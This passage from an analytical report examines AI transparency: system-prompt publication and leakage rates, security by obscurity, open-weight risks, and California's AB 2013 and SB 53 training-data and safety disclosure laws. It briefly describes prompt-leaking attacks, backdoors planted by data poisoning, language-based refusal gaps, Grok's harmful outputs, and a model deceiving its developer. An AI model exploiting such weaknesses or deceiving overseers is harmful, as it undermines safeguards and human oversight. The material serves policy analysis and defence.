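Anthropic and Meta also reported breakouts, and Bonta's suit names neither of them, so OpenAI's experience doesn't show that reporting an incident gets a developer sued. OpenAI's attack may have been worse than the others, or just better known. A fair test would compare similar incidents that some developers disclosed and others concealed, but concealed incidents stay out of the record unless someone leaks them or a subpoena reveals them.

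In the meantime, if other developers' lawyers blame OpenAI's troubles on its candour in August, they will advise saying less after the next incident, even if the suits would have come anyway.

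## Whether secrecy protects a model: system prompts, safeguards and security details

Lawyers advise developers to say less, and developers also cite security as a reason to withhold information, as Google did with details of its training data and compute. System prompts are a good test of that reason because some developers publish theirs, most don't, and researchers have measured how often hidden ones leak.

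### Who publishes system prompts

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024 with those for three Claude models and promised to post later changes, as Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted in *Anthropic Release Notes*. The archive partly covers Claude's website and apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it holds one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic also leaves out the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

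xAI followed in May 2025, after its chatbot Grok made claims about violence against white people in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). That July, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed another instruction in the prompt. Willison pointed out that the instruction did not appear anywhere in the prompts xAI had published. By September 2026, SpaceXAI's public list of its code repositories showed no update to the Grok prompts since the previous November.

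The other seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in summer 2026 published no prompts for their deployed models. They were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The institute did not grade AI21 Labs or IBM, which do publish a default prompt. Little had changed since the institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which also found prompts only from Anthropic and xAI.

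### How often hidden prompts leak

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 apps on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. Of these, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, with rates on each platform between 81% and 93.5%.

About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions to keep the prompt secret. That figure doesn't show whether such instructions help, because it leaves out the 136 apps that didn't leak. But even if all 136 had a secrecy instruction, about 80% of the apps with one would still have leaked. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable.

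These apps came mostly from outside developers, and the chatbots that AI companies run themselves may be better protected. Still, someone extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic had trained the model on the document, so it wasn't in the system prompt.

System prompts leak so often that keeping one secret mainly hides it from people who don't try to get it, such as ordinary customers. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the prompt enforces that limit, the bank has a serious weakness whether or not anyone reads the prompt. Attackers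 can also work out many of a chatbot's rules by testing what it refuses.

When Anthropic began publishing, some people in the industry warned that criminals might benefit. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported those warnings but judged that the threat had not risen significantly.

### What publishing a prompt still costs

Every prompt that Yang and colleagues recovered revealed enough about how the app worked for someone to clone it. For a small company that builds an app on someone else's model, the prompt may be most of the product, so publishing it could be expensive. A large developer's main asset is the model, which a rival can't copy from the system prompt.

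About 1.6% of the leaked prompts also contained access secrets, such as the key that a popular travel-planning app used to call a mapping service. These should never have been in the prompts, and developers can move them elsewhere before publishing. Details of tools and workflows appeared in 5.1%. They are harder to remove because the model relies on them, and an attacker can use them to choose which functions to target.

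This may be why Anthropic leaves out its tool descriptions, although the omission doesn't hide much. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described the rules for using it and said they came from a separate block of instructions.

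Published prompts also hint at a company's products and legal worries. Comparing the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Willison found a long new section telling Claude not to reproduce song lyrics. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, which he doubted was a coincidence. Another new section forbade drawing copyrighted characters, and he guessed that the model had become good enough at drawing for this to matter. Anthropic had also dropped some instructions meant to discourage users from becoming dependent on Claude, a deletion that a plaintiff in a chatbot case could try to use against the company.

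Disclosing a system prompt can also embarrass its developer. Willison (2026) quoted a passage from OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex that told GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins, gremlins or trolls unless they were relevant. Publicity about this passage probably did OpenAI no harm. xAI had more to lose because it had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reported.

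A large developer probably loses little by publishing its system prompts if they contain no passwords and nothing shameful. It may lose somewhat more by publishing the tool descriptions.

### Security by obscurity

Computer security specialists have long debated whether hiding how a system works protects it. They call relying on this kind of secrecy "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. The users still need a secret key, but a stolen key is much easier to replace than a whole system.

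In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that secrecy can help a well-built system, since an attacker must first learn how it works. They object to making secrecy the main defence because it creates a false sense of security and tends to produce weaker designs over time. Someone else may still find a hidden flaw.

Advocates of openness argue that many independent reviewers will find flaws sooner than a few employees. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who warned that this works only if people study the code and developers fix the problems promptly. Attackers read the code too, so defenders have to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. To give developers time, researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had a chance to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

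### Do the conditions hold for AI models?

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on fully transparent language models, whose developers publish the weights, most or all of the training data, and the code and documentation showing how they built the model. Examples include OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Apple's OpenELM. The survey reports no new experiments, but many of the studies it draws on are experimental.

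Models are harder to review than ordinary software. A programmer can read code and predict what it will do, but nobody can reliably do that with a model's weights. Frontier training data is too vast to inspect closely, and experiments have shown that a few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data, because retraining is expensive and would almost certainly give different weights. One method of verifying training has worked on models with about a billion parameters, but it isn't yet practical for frontier models.

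Openness does help with some checks. Reviewers can find malicious scripts in the pipeline because it is mostly ordinary code. Anyone with the training data can search it for test questions and measure the overlap, which no company in the transparency index reported.

Repairs are a bigger problem. Most software patches change only a few lines, but quick fixes to a model, such as extra training to remove a behaviour, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. Retraining from scratch costs far more. Even if the developer fixes the flaw, an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old version and cheaply strip out its safety training. Law-abiding users who install the safer model do not protect other people who might be harmed by a bioweapon.

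A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model or change its filters for every user at once. OpenAI has reportedly blocked the extraction of hidden reasoning, which suggests that some weaknesses can be fixed. Prompt leaks have been harder to fix. All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but none had a standard, effective fix. OpenAI states in its bug bounty policy that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

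Whether defenders act faster than attackers is less certain. Zingg and colleagues think attackers have the advantage with fully transparent models, partly because finding a flaw now depends mainly on using enough computing power, and attackers may have more reason to use it. They argue this rather than measure it, and call for research on how much risk each kind of openness adds. There is stronger evidence that openness helps with particular attacks. Experiments have found that attacks using a model's weights can outperform the best attacks without them, and that some also work on other models.

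Defenders learn from open models too, and much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models started with work on open ones. Zingg and colleagues also list benefits outside security, including cheaper hosting, better performance in neglected languages and protection against losing access. They don't recommend one level of openness for everyone. For users who want to run and customise a model themselves, they suggest publishing only the weights may be best, because publishing the data would add legal risk and do little to help users check the model's safety. A regulator that needs to see more could inspect a closed model privately.

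The conditions for open scrutiny therefore hold fairly well for the code around a model, but poorly for weights that anyone can download. They hold partly for a closed model, because the developer can fix its filters quickly but may not be able to fix the model itself.

### How much security details help an attacker

The same reasoning gives a rough order for information about safeguards:

| What the developer discloses | What an attacker gains | Main support |
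|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Very little, because refusals reveal most safeguards anyway | Argument |
| How often it works | An idea of whether an attack is worth trying | Argument |
| How it is designed | Help in making a request it will miss | Some experiments |
| A gap that nobody has repaired | A method that works now | Experiments |

Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their weights from theft, mostly with details that carry little risk. A company that says it encrypts its weights and limits staff access gives a thief almost no help, but naming the staff who hold the keys would be reckless.

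Publishing an overall success rate for a safeguard is also fairly harmless, but publishing a detailed breakdown might not be. In experiments, some models were more likely to answer harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data. A table of refusal rates by language would show an attacker which language to use.

Details of a safeguard's design can help attackers. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has access to a model's guardrails, and research indicating that people who know how a developer filters its training data can get poisoned text past the filter. The filtering research partly supports Google's claim that describing training data could help people poison it, although it concerns the filters more than the size or sources of the data. A developer that can't safely describe a safeguard is relying to some extent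 on obscurity. By Kerckhoffs's standard such a safeguard is weak, though relying on obscurity may be reasonable when secrecy is one of several layers of protection.

Unrepaired gaps are the most dangerous details to publish. The attacks that Yang and colleagues used were already circulating in open-source security communities, and they still worked on more than 80% of the apps on every platform. Coordinated disclosure works less well for these gaps, because delaying publication helps only if a fix arrives. Yang and colleagues reported the leaks privately, then published the rates without saying which rate belonged to which platform. A developer could likewise say how many serious gaps it knows of and how long they have been open, without explaining how to exploit them.

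The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only five of the 30 AI agents in an index had any published security incidents or concerns.

### Biological and cyber evaluations

Scores from tests of dangerous abilities are usually much safer to publish than the tests themselves. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. An attacker learns from those figures that such flaws are plentiful and that Mythos would be worth stealing or misusing. But an attacker who had a list of the flaws and the attack code could break into other people's computers.

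Software suppliers can patch the flaws, so a developer can publish most of the list later with much less risk. Biology has no equivalent of a patch, so if a test asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the marking guide may amount to instructions that will still work in a year. The developer can instead publish the score, the number and type of questions, and how human experts did on them. This case for secrecy is based on what the materials contain. Measuring the danger directly would require testing whether people with the marking guide got further than people without it, which would be hard to do safely.

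Hiding the questions also stops later models from memorising them, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. An independent evaluator could rerun it in private, though its findings may not reach the public in full. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Revealing trade secrets harms a developer's competitive position, even when the evaluation is about security.

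Security is a good reason to withhold biology questions, detailed filter designs and unrepaired gaps, but a poor one for withholding overall results. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents in the index disclosed no internal safety results, according to the University of Cambridge, and 23 of the agents had no published data from outside testing. Attackers would learn little from summary figures, so most of these developers probably either have another reason for withholding results or have no results to publish.

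## What developers publish when the law requires it

Disclosure laws offer a way to test the reasons developers give for not publishing safety information. A company has reason to sue, withdraw its product or risk a penalty if it would lose a great deal by publishing, but little reason to resist if it would lose little. The test works only if the law requires the information that companies say is too damaging to publish.

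### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to Californians, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 topics it must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and state the types of data points and roughly how many there are. They must say whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also describe any cleaning or processing, state when they collected the data and when they first used it, and say whether they used synthetic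 (model-generated) data.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that the law has no exemption for trade secrets. It exempts only certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence. But the legislature never defined "high-level", and Goodwin found no official guidance on how to tell an adequate summary from one that gives away a trade secret, so each developer decides for itself how much to write.

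AB 2013 also sets no penalties of its own. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). As in California's suit against OpenAI, the size of any penalty would depend mostly on how a court counted the violations.

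### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wrote

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in about 300 words. Anthropic's summary is longer and answers the topics one by one. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* examines Anthropic's summary closely and quotes many of its answers.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
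|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages, commercial suppliers, labelling services, users who opted in, data it generates itself |
| Amount | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Types | Text, images, audio, audiovisual material | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
| Copyright and similar rights | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain | Data may include material that others hold rights in, and some is in the public domain |
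| Personal information | Some data may include it | Web data "incidentally" includes it |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model, with a reference to the system cards |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

Neither company names a dataset, a website or a supplier. Anthropic had already listed nearly the same kinds of sources in its Claude 4 system card, months before the law took effect, so the law led it to disclose almost nothing new on the most sensitive topic. IBM voluntarily publishes more about its licensed data than either company has published because of the law.

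The figures for the amount of data are of little use. OpenAI's "trillions" is plausible for a modern model, but Anthropic's "billions" is almost certainly far too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Johnston thinks Anthropic's figure is between 10,000 and a million times too low.

OpenAI's dates are more specific. It puts first use in 2021, but GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest public model at the time. Anthropic also said its data may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that web pages or acquired datasets do, which would be true of any company that has trained a model on the web.

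Johnston also suspects omissions. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and its summary doesn't mention scanned books, unless they count as data from a commercial supplier. The omission is revealing because everyone who followed the case already knew about the scanning, and naming the source would have added little legal risk after a court ruled that buying and scanning printed books was fair use. Johnston's complaint that the summary leaves out pirated books is weaker, because AB 2013 covers data used for training and Anthropic has denied training any commercial model on the LibGen and PiLiMi books.

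xAI published its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California to block the law. It described the document as a high-level disclosure that reveals none of its trade secrets. Popular AI reports that xAI, too, names only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Johnston considers the OpenAI and xAI summaries as vague as Anthropic's, and thinks Anthropic's may be the best of the three.

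Anthropic may have used AI to write its summary. The AI detector Pangram classified it as entirely AI-generated, and the file's title still began with the word "DRAFT". When Johnston asked Claude to write a deliberately vague policy for an imaginary AI company, some of its phrases nearly matched Anthropic's. Johnston overstates the case by turning the detector's low false-alarm rate directly into a 99.99% probability that the summary was AI-generated, but the combined evidence is fairly persuasive. If Anthropic did produce the summary this way, preparing it took almost no work, because nobody had to look anything up. Finding out whether the datasets really contain aggregate consumer information would have taken an investigation.

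Goodwin explains the vagueness about copyright more sympathetically, saying that developers often can't verify the licensing status of data from the web or third parties. That is true of many individual files, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave out the names of its suppliers, which it must know because it pays them.

These summaries probably influence smaller developers. According to Goodwin, many had been waiting to see what the largest companies published and were likely to base their own summaries on it.

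### xAI's case against the law

xAI makes three constitutional claims in xAI v. Bonta. It says that California is taking its trade secrets without compensation, that the state is forcing it to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow. In Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, a lawyer warns that the case could invalidate or "defang" transparency laws across the country.

The takings claim rests on the 1984 Supreme Court decision Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, which held that trade secrets can be property. xAI's more ambitious argument is that California is appropriating the secrets outright, but Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on that theory. The more conventional argument is that the law interferes with the secrets so much that it amounts to a taking. A court deciding this weighs the economic damage to the company, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company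 could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in producing it.

Monsanto's expectation of secrecy mattered most in its case. The company had given pesticide data to the federal government under a promise of secrecy, and the court held that publishing that data would be a taking. It allowed the government to publish data that Monsanto submitted after the promise had lapsed. xAI says it had no reason to expect a rule like AB 2013, which it learned of a year after it started operating. Hattingh answers that nobody had a settled right to keep summaries of AI training data secret, because such summaries are a new kind of information. Hattingh adds that California already requires companies to disclose the chemicals in products such as cookware and pesticides.

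Hattingh sees some merit in xAI's position. Training-data summaries are less obviously useful to consumers than food ingredient lists, and disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of the public interest. And although a company can avoid future disclosure by leaving the California market, it can't undo having offered a product there since 2022.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets might be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry rather than itself. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency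 Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI came closer on compelled speech. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied a more lenient test. He said it strained credulity to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he also found too little evidence to say whether California was demanding more than it needed, and concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). On vagueness, he observed that xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own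 complaint.

xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from 28 scholars and civil society groups, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) all support California. Legal Advocates is also suing OpenAI over Hugging Face. When the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the duty to publish remains in force in the meantime.

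### Would a partial list of sources help rivals?

xAI argues that even an incomplete account of its sources could tell competitors which data to collect. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives the company's example. If OpenAI learned that xAI was training on an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly acquire it. California replies that xAI has never identified a specific secret that the law would make it publish.

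Both points can be true. How much a developer loses by naming a source depends on roughly three things:

competitive cost of naming a source ≈ chance that rivals don't know about it × chance that they can get it × what they gain from it

Disclosing the use of a well-known web archive would barely help rivals, because every large developer already knows about it. Disclosing the use of posts on X, the social network that xAI owns, would also help them little, since they can guess that xAI uses the posts but need its permission to do the same. Disclosure would help rivals a lot only if the source is obscure, available to them and valuable, such as a little-known archive of technical manuals whose owner would license it to anyone. xAI may well have a few such sources, and a partial list could reveal them, so the company's argument is sound for those sources.

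But this argument doesn't justify leaving out everything else. Courts let companies describe trade secrets in sealed filings, so xAI could have shown Bernal one such dataset without publishing its name. The argument is also weakest for the older models that the law covers, such as the first version of Grok.

In its lawsuit, xAI argues that AB 2013 harms it by demanding a lot, although the company has published very little. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's brief calling the rule "classic commercial speech". California also tells the court that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. If it wins on that basis, it may find it harder to insist on names from OpenAI or Anthropic.

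The state declined to promise that it wouldn't take action against xAI over the company's short summary. This helped Bernal conclude that the threat was real enough for xAI to bring the case.

### Safety frameworks under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and mostly to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

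These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report with a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They report critical safety incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The definition is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack did not meet it.

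The threshold of 10^26 operations may exclude more models than the legislature expected. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, which suggests that the duty to publish a transparency report didn't apply to them. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a developer that would rather publish nothing could train efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

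A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised this approach in draft bills then before four state legislatures. The legal definition of a trade secret can cover a company's architecture, system prompts, compute, failed experiments and even its pursuit of a particular capability. Usually only a court can settle whether a claim is valid, so until someone goes to court, a company has good reason to treat anything that might be a trade secret as one. The drafts gave the state no procedure for contesting a redaction.

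Valid redactions can also cause problems. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient new safety test, which a competitor could reconstruct from its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the entire procedure, and the public could not judge whether the test was any good.

Hattingh also worries about future laws. If states promise now that trade secrets are always exempt, companies can later argue, as Monsanto did, that they invested in reliance on that promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on publishing tobacco ingredients, even though the state had made no explicit promise, because companies had traditionally been able to keep the ingredients secret. An exemption that does the public little harm in 2026 could therefore make it much harder to pass a stricter law in 2030.

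SB 53 allows redactions and AB 2013 has no such exemption, but SB 53 may permit less secrecy in practice. A developer that redacts part of its SB 53 framework has to mark the gap and give a reason, while one that writes "third-party data" in its AB 2013 training-data summary gives no sign that anything is missing. Developers can also omit details unnoticed under SB 53, because they choose how much detail to put in their frameworks. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic had visible redactions because METR wrote the details down before Anthropic removed them. A company that drafts its own document can leave such details out from the start, so a framework with no redactions may contain less than one with many.

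Companies also have a new reason to be vague. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework, so a precise promise is riskier than it was when frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic responded by writing a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its older, voluntary policy. xAI objected more than any other company to describing its datasets, but it was ready to describe its safety plans. It dated its framework 31 December 2025, two days after it sued over training data.

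### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's model. All three states require transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. New York sets up an office to oversee developers and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

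Under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies can't meet this requirement by writing a document. The rest of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Nobody yet knows what the audits will find or how much of them the public will see.

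The political history suggests which duties companies mind. New York's legislature originally passed both an audit requirement and a duty to publish a framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state quietly dropped the audit requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, while the duty to publish survived. Technology companies lobbied hard against the Illinois bill as well, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. An audit is far more dangerous to a company than publication because an auditor can discover that the company isn't doing what it published.

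The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. A developer with demanding, specific commitments will have more ways to fail than one that promises to take appropriate measures. Audits could therefore lead developers to write vaguer frameworks, unless someone also judges whether the commitments are adequate.

### Europe's more specific template

The European Union requires more detail about training data than California does. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and the European Commission explained what this means in a template it issued in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used. For data they scraped from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they scraped from each. Small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever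 is fewer. Developers must also give the size of the data in broad bands, the names of their web crawlers and the period in which the crawlers collected data.

If Books3 was large enough that it had to be listed, a developer that had trained on it could hardly complete the European summary honestly without revealing something authors would recognise. The summary could therefore expose developers to far more legal liability than anything OpenAI or Anthropic wrote for California. The Commission protected commercial secrets in other parts of the form. Developers have to say whether they have licensing deals with rights holders but not with whom, so a rival learns little about which private archives are worth buying.

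The duty applies to models released since August 2025, while companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The Commission could begin fining companies in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can therefore put off describing its older and perhaps more doubtful data for another year.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps companies show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, developers give much of the information, including compute and energy use, to regulators on request or to businesses that build on the model, and don't have to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As in California, xAI accepted duties about safety and resisted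 those about its data, which is good evidence that it considers the data duties more costly. xAI must still comply with the Act itself.

### Who bears the preparation cost

Industry groups often argue that disclosure rules burden small firms most. This argument is much stronger for AB 2013 than for the safety laws, because AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Goodwin warns that the law may cover many companies outside the AI industry.

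The cost of preparing a disclosure is largely fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a proper review of training data cost $50,000 in staff time and legal fees, to take an illustrative figure, a startup with $1 million in revenue would spend 5% of it, and a company at the safety laws' $500 million threshold would spend 0.01%. Small firms also know less about their training data. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model can describe its own few thousand examples but has to rely on the original developer for the rest, and if that developer discloses only "publicly available data", the business has no details to pass on. Whether AB 2013 makes the business responsible for that part is still unsettled, and Bernal left open a similar question about licensed systems.

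SB 53 and the Illinois act mostly avoid this problem. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that Illinois, like California, places most of its obligations on developers with revenue above $500 million. For companies of that size, the concern is how much work each additional state adds. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts 150 state AI laws, but says the three frontier laws seem intentionally coordinated. They match closely enough that one framework with small variations should satisfy most of the publishing requirements in all three states. The Illinois audits are more costly, because a company has to pay an outside firm every year and give its staff time to answer the auditors' questions.

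### Low cost or low demands?

Companies have complied with AB 2013 at little cost, but they did so by leaving out the information they had described as costly to disclose. A summary that names no sources can't help a rival buy the same data or an author find a stolen book. The low cost of complying is therefore almost no evidence of what naming the sources would cost.

If naming sources did developers little harm, at least one of the three companies would probably have done it, if only to look better than its competitors. Instead, all three stopped at about the same point, and xAI went to court to avoid going further. This is some evidence that naming sources would hurt them, but it doesn't show whether they fear rivals, copyright holders or both. xAI's lawyers stress rivals, but they would have done so in any case, because only secrecy from rivals supports a trade-secret claim.

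Some of the weaknesses in these disclosures protect nothing of value. Anthropic left out the date when it first used its data and gave an implausible number of tokens, probably because it expected nobody to check. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) noted in January that California had not yet enforced the law.

An enforcement action would be more informative than another year of letting companies interpret the law for themselves. If California demanded the missing dates and a realistic size range, and companies supplied them within a week, that would show they had left them out to avoid the effort. If it demanded the names of datasets, companies would have to decide whether disclosure was worse than a penalty. The same companies face a similar choice over Europe's domain lists, with much larger fines.

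## What earlier disclosure rules cost firms in other industries

AI disclosure laws are too new to show what a demanding rule would cost, and companies have revealed little under them so far. Some other industries have had disclosure rules for longer, and researchers have compared firms under different rules, or the same firms before and after a rule changed.

### Drilling recipes in Pennsylvania

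Shale gas drilling provides the closest thing to a direct measurement of competitive cost. Drillers extract the gas by fracking, which means pumping water, sand and chemicals into the shale until it cracks. The chemicals typically make up only 2% to 3% of the fluid, but which ones a driller chooses can greatly affect how much gas comes out. Drillers keep their recipes secret instead of patenting them, much as AI developers do with their training methods.

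In February 2011 Pennsylvania began requiring drillers to send the state a list of the chemicals used in each well. These lists were difficult for rivals to get, because a visitor had to file a records request, wait three or four weeks for an appointment and then read about 25 documents a day. In April 2012 the state made drillers post the lists on FracFocus, a public website. Pennsylvania already required detailed reports of how much gas each well produced, so a competitor could now compare the chemicals used in a well with its output.

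*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) uses the recipes for 4,862 wells, including some from the period when rivals could not easily see them. Its comparison relies on delays in posting. Even after April 2012, half of the recipes took more than 49 days to appear online, so a company planning a new well could see some of its rivals' recent recipes but not others.

To measure copying, they gave each pair of wells a similarity score from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (the same chemicals). If A is the share of the first well's fluid made up of ingredients that the second well also used, and B is the same share for the second well, then:

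similarity = (A × B) ÷ (A + B − A × B)

Two wells with 80% of their fluid in common would score about 0.67 for similarity. Wells from different companies were more alike when the second company could have seen the first one's recipe before it started work. This held after adjusting for the date, the time between the two wells and the distance between them.

Copying productive companies was also associated with better wells: the more closely a well resembled those companies' recent wells, the more gas it tended to produce per foot over six months. For an otherwise average well drilled by a company called Hunt in the north-east of the state, moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter for resemblance raised predicted output from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot, or 29%. A similar increase in the amount of fluid raised it by 16%. Resembling good recipes that outsiders could not yet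 see made no detectable difference.

Companies also experimented less after public disclosure began. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as an experiment if its chemicals did not fit any cluster among the 1,000 most recent wells. The share of wells that were experiments fell from 6.6% to 3.8%. The drop was especially large among the most productive companies, whose experiments rivals copied most.

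### How far the drilling evidence goes

The evidence that disclosure led to copying is stronger than the evidence that it reduced experimentation, because posting delays provide a comparison group for copying. The estimated fall in experiments comes from comparing one state before and after its disclosure law, with no comparison to a similar state that lacked one. The researchers checked that gas prices did not explain the fall, but drillers may have experimented less because they had already found recipes that worked.

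The productivity result is also puzzling, because a good recipe helped only when it was visible, even though rock responds to a chemical in the same way whether or not the driller read about it on a website. In an unfinished draft, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) suggest that the public form also showed rivals where the well was, and therefore what kind of shale the recipe suited. They found a benefit only when the recipe was visible and both wells were in the same part of Pennsylvania. They said they were not claiming that disclosure caused the gain.

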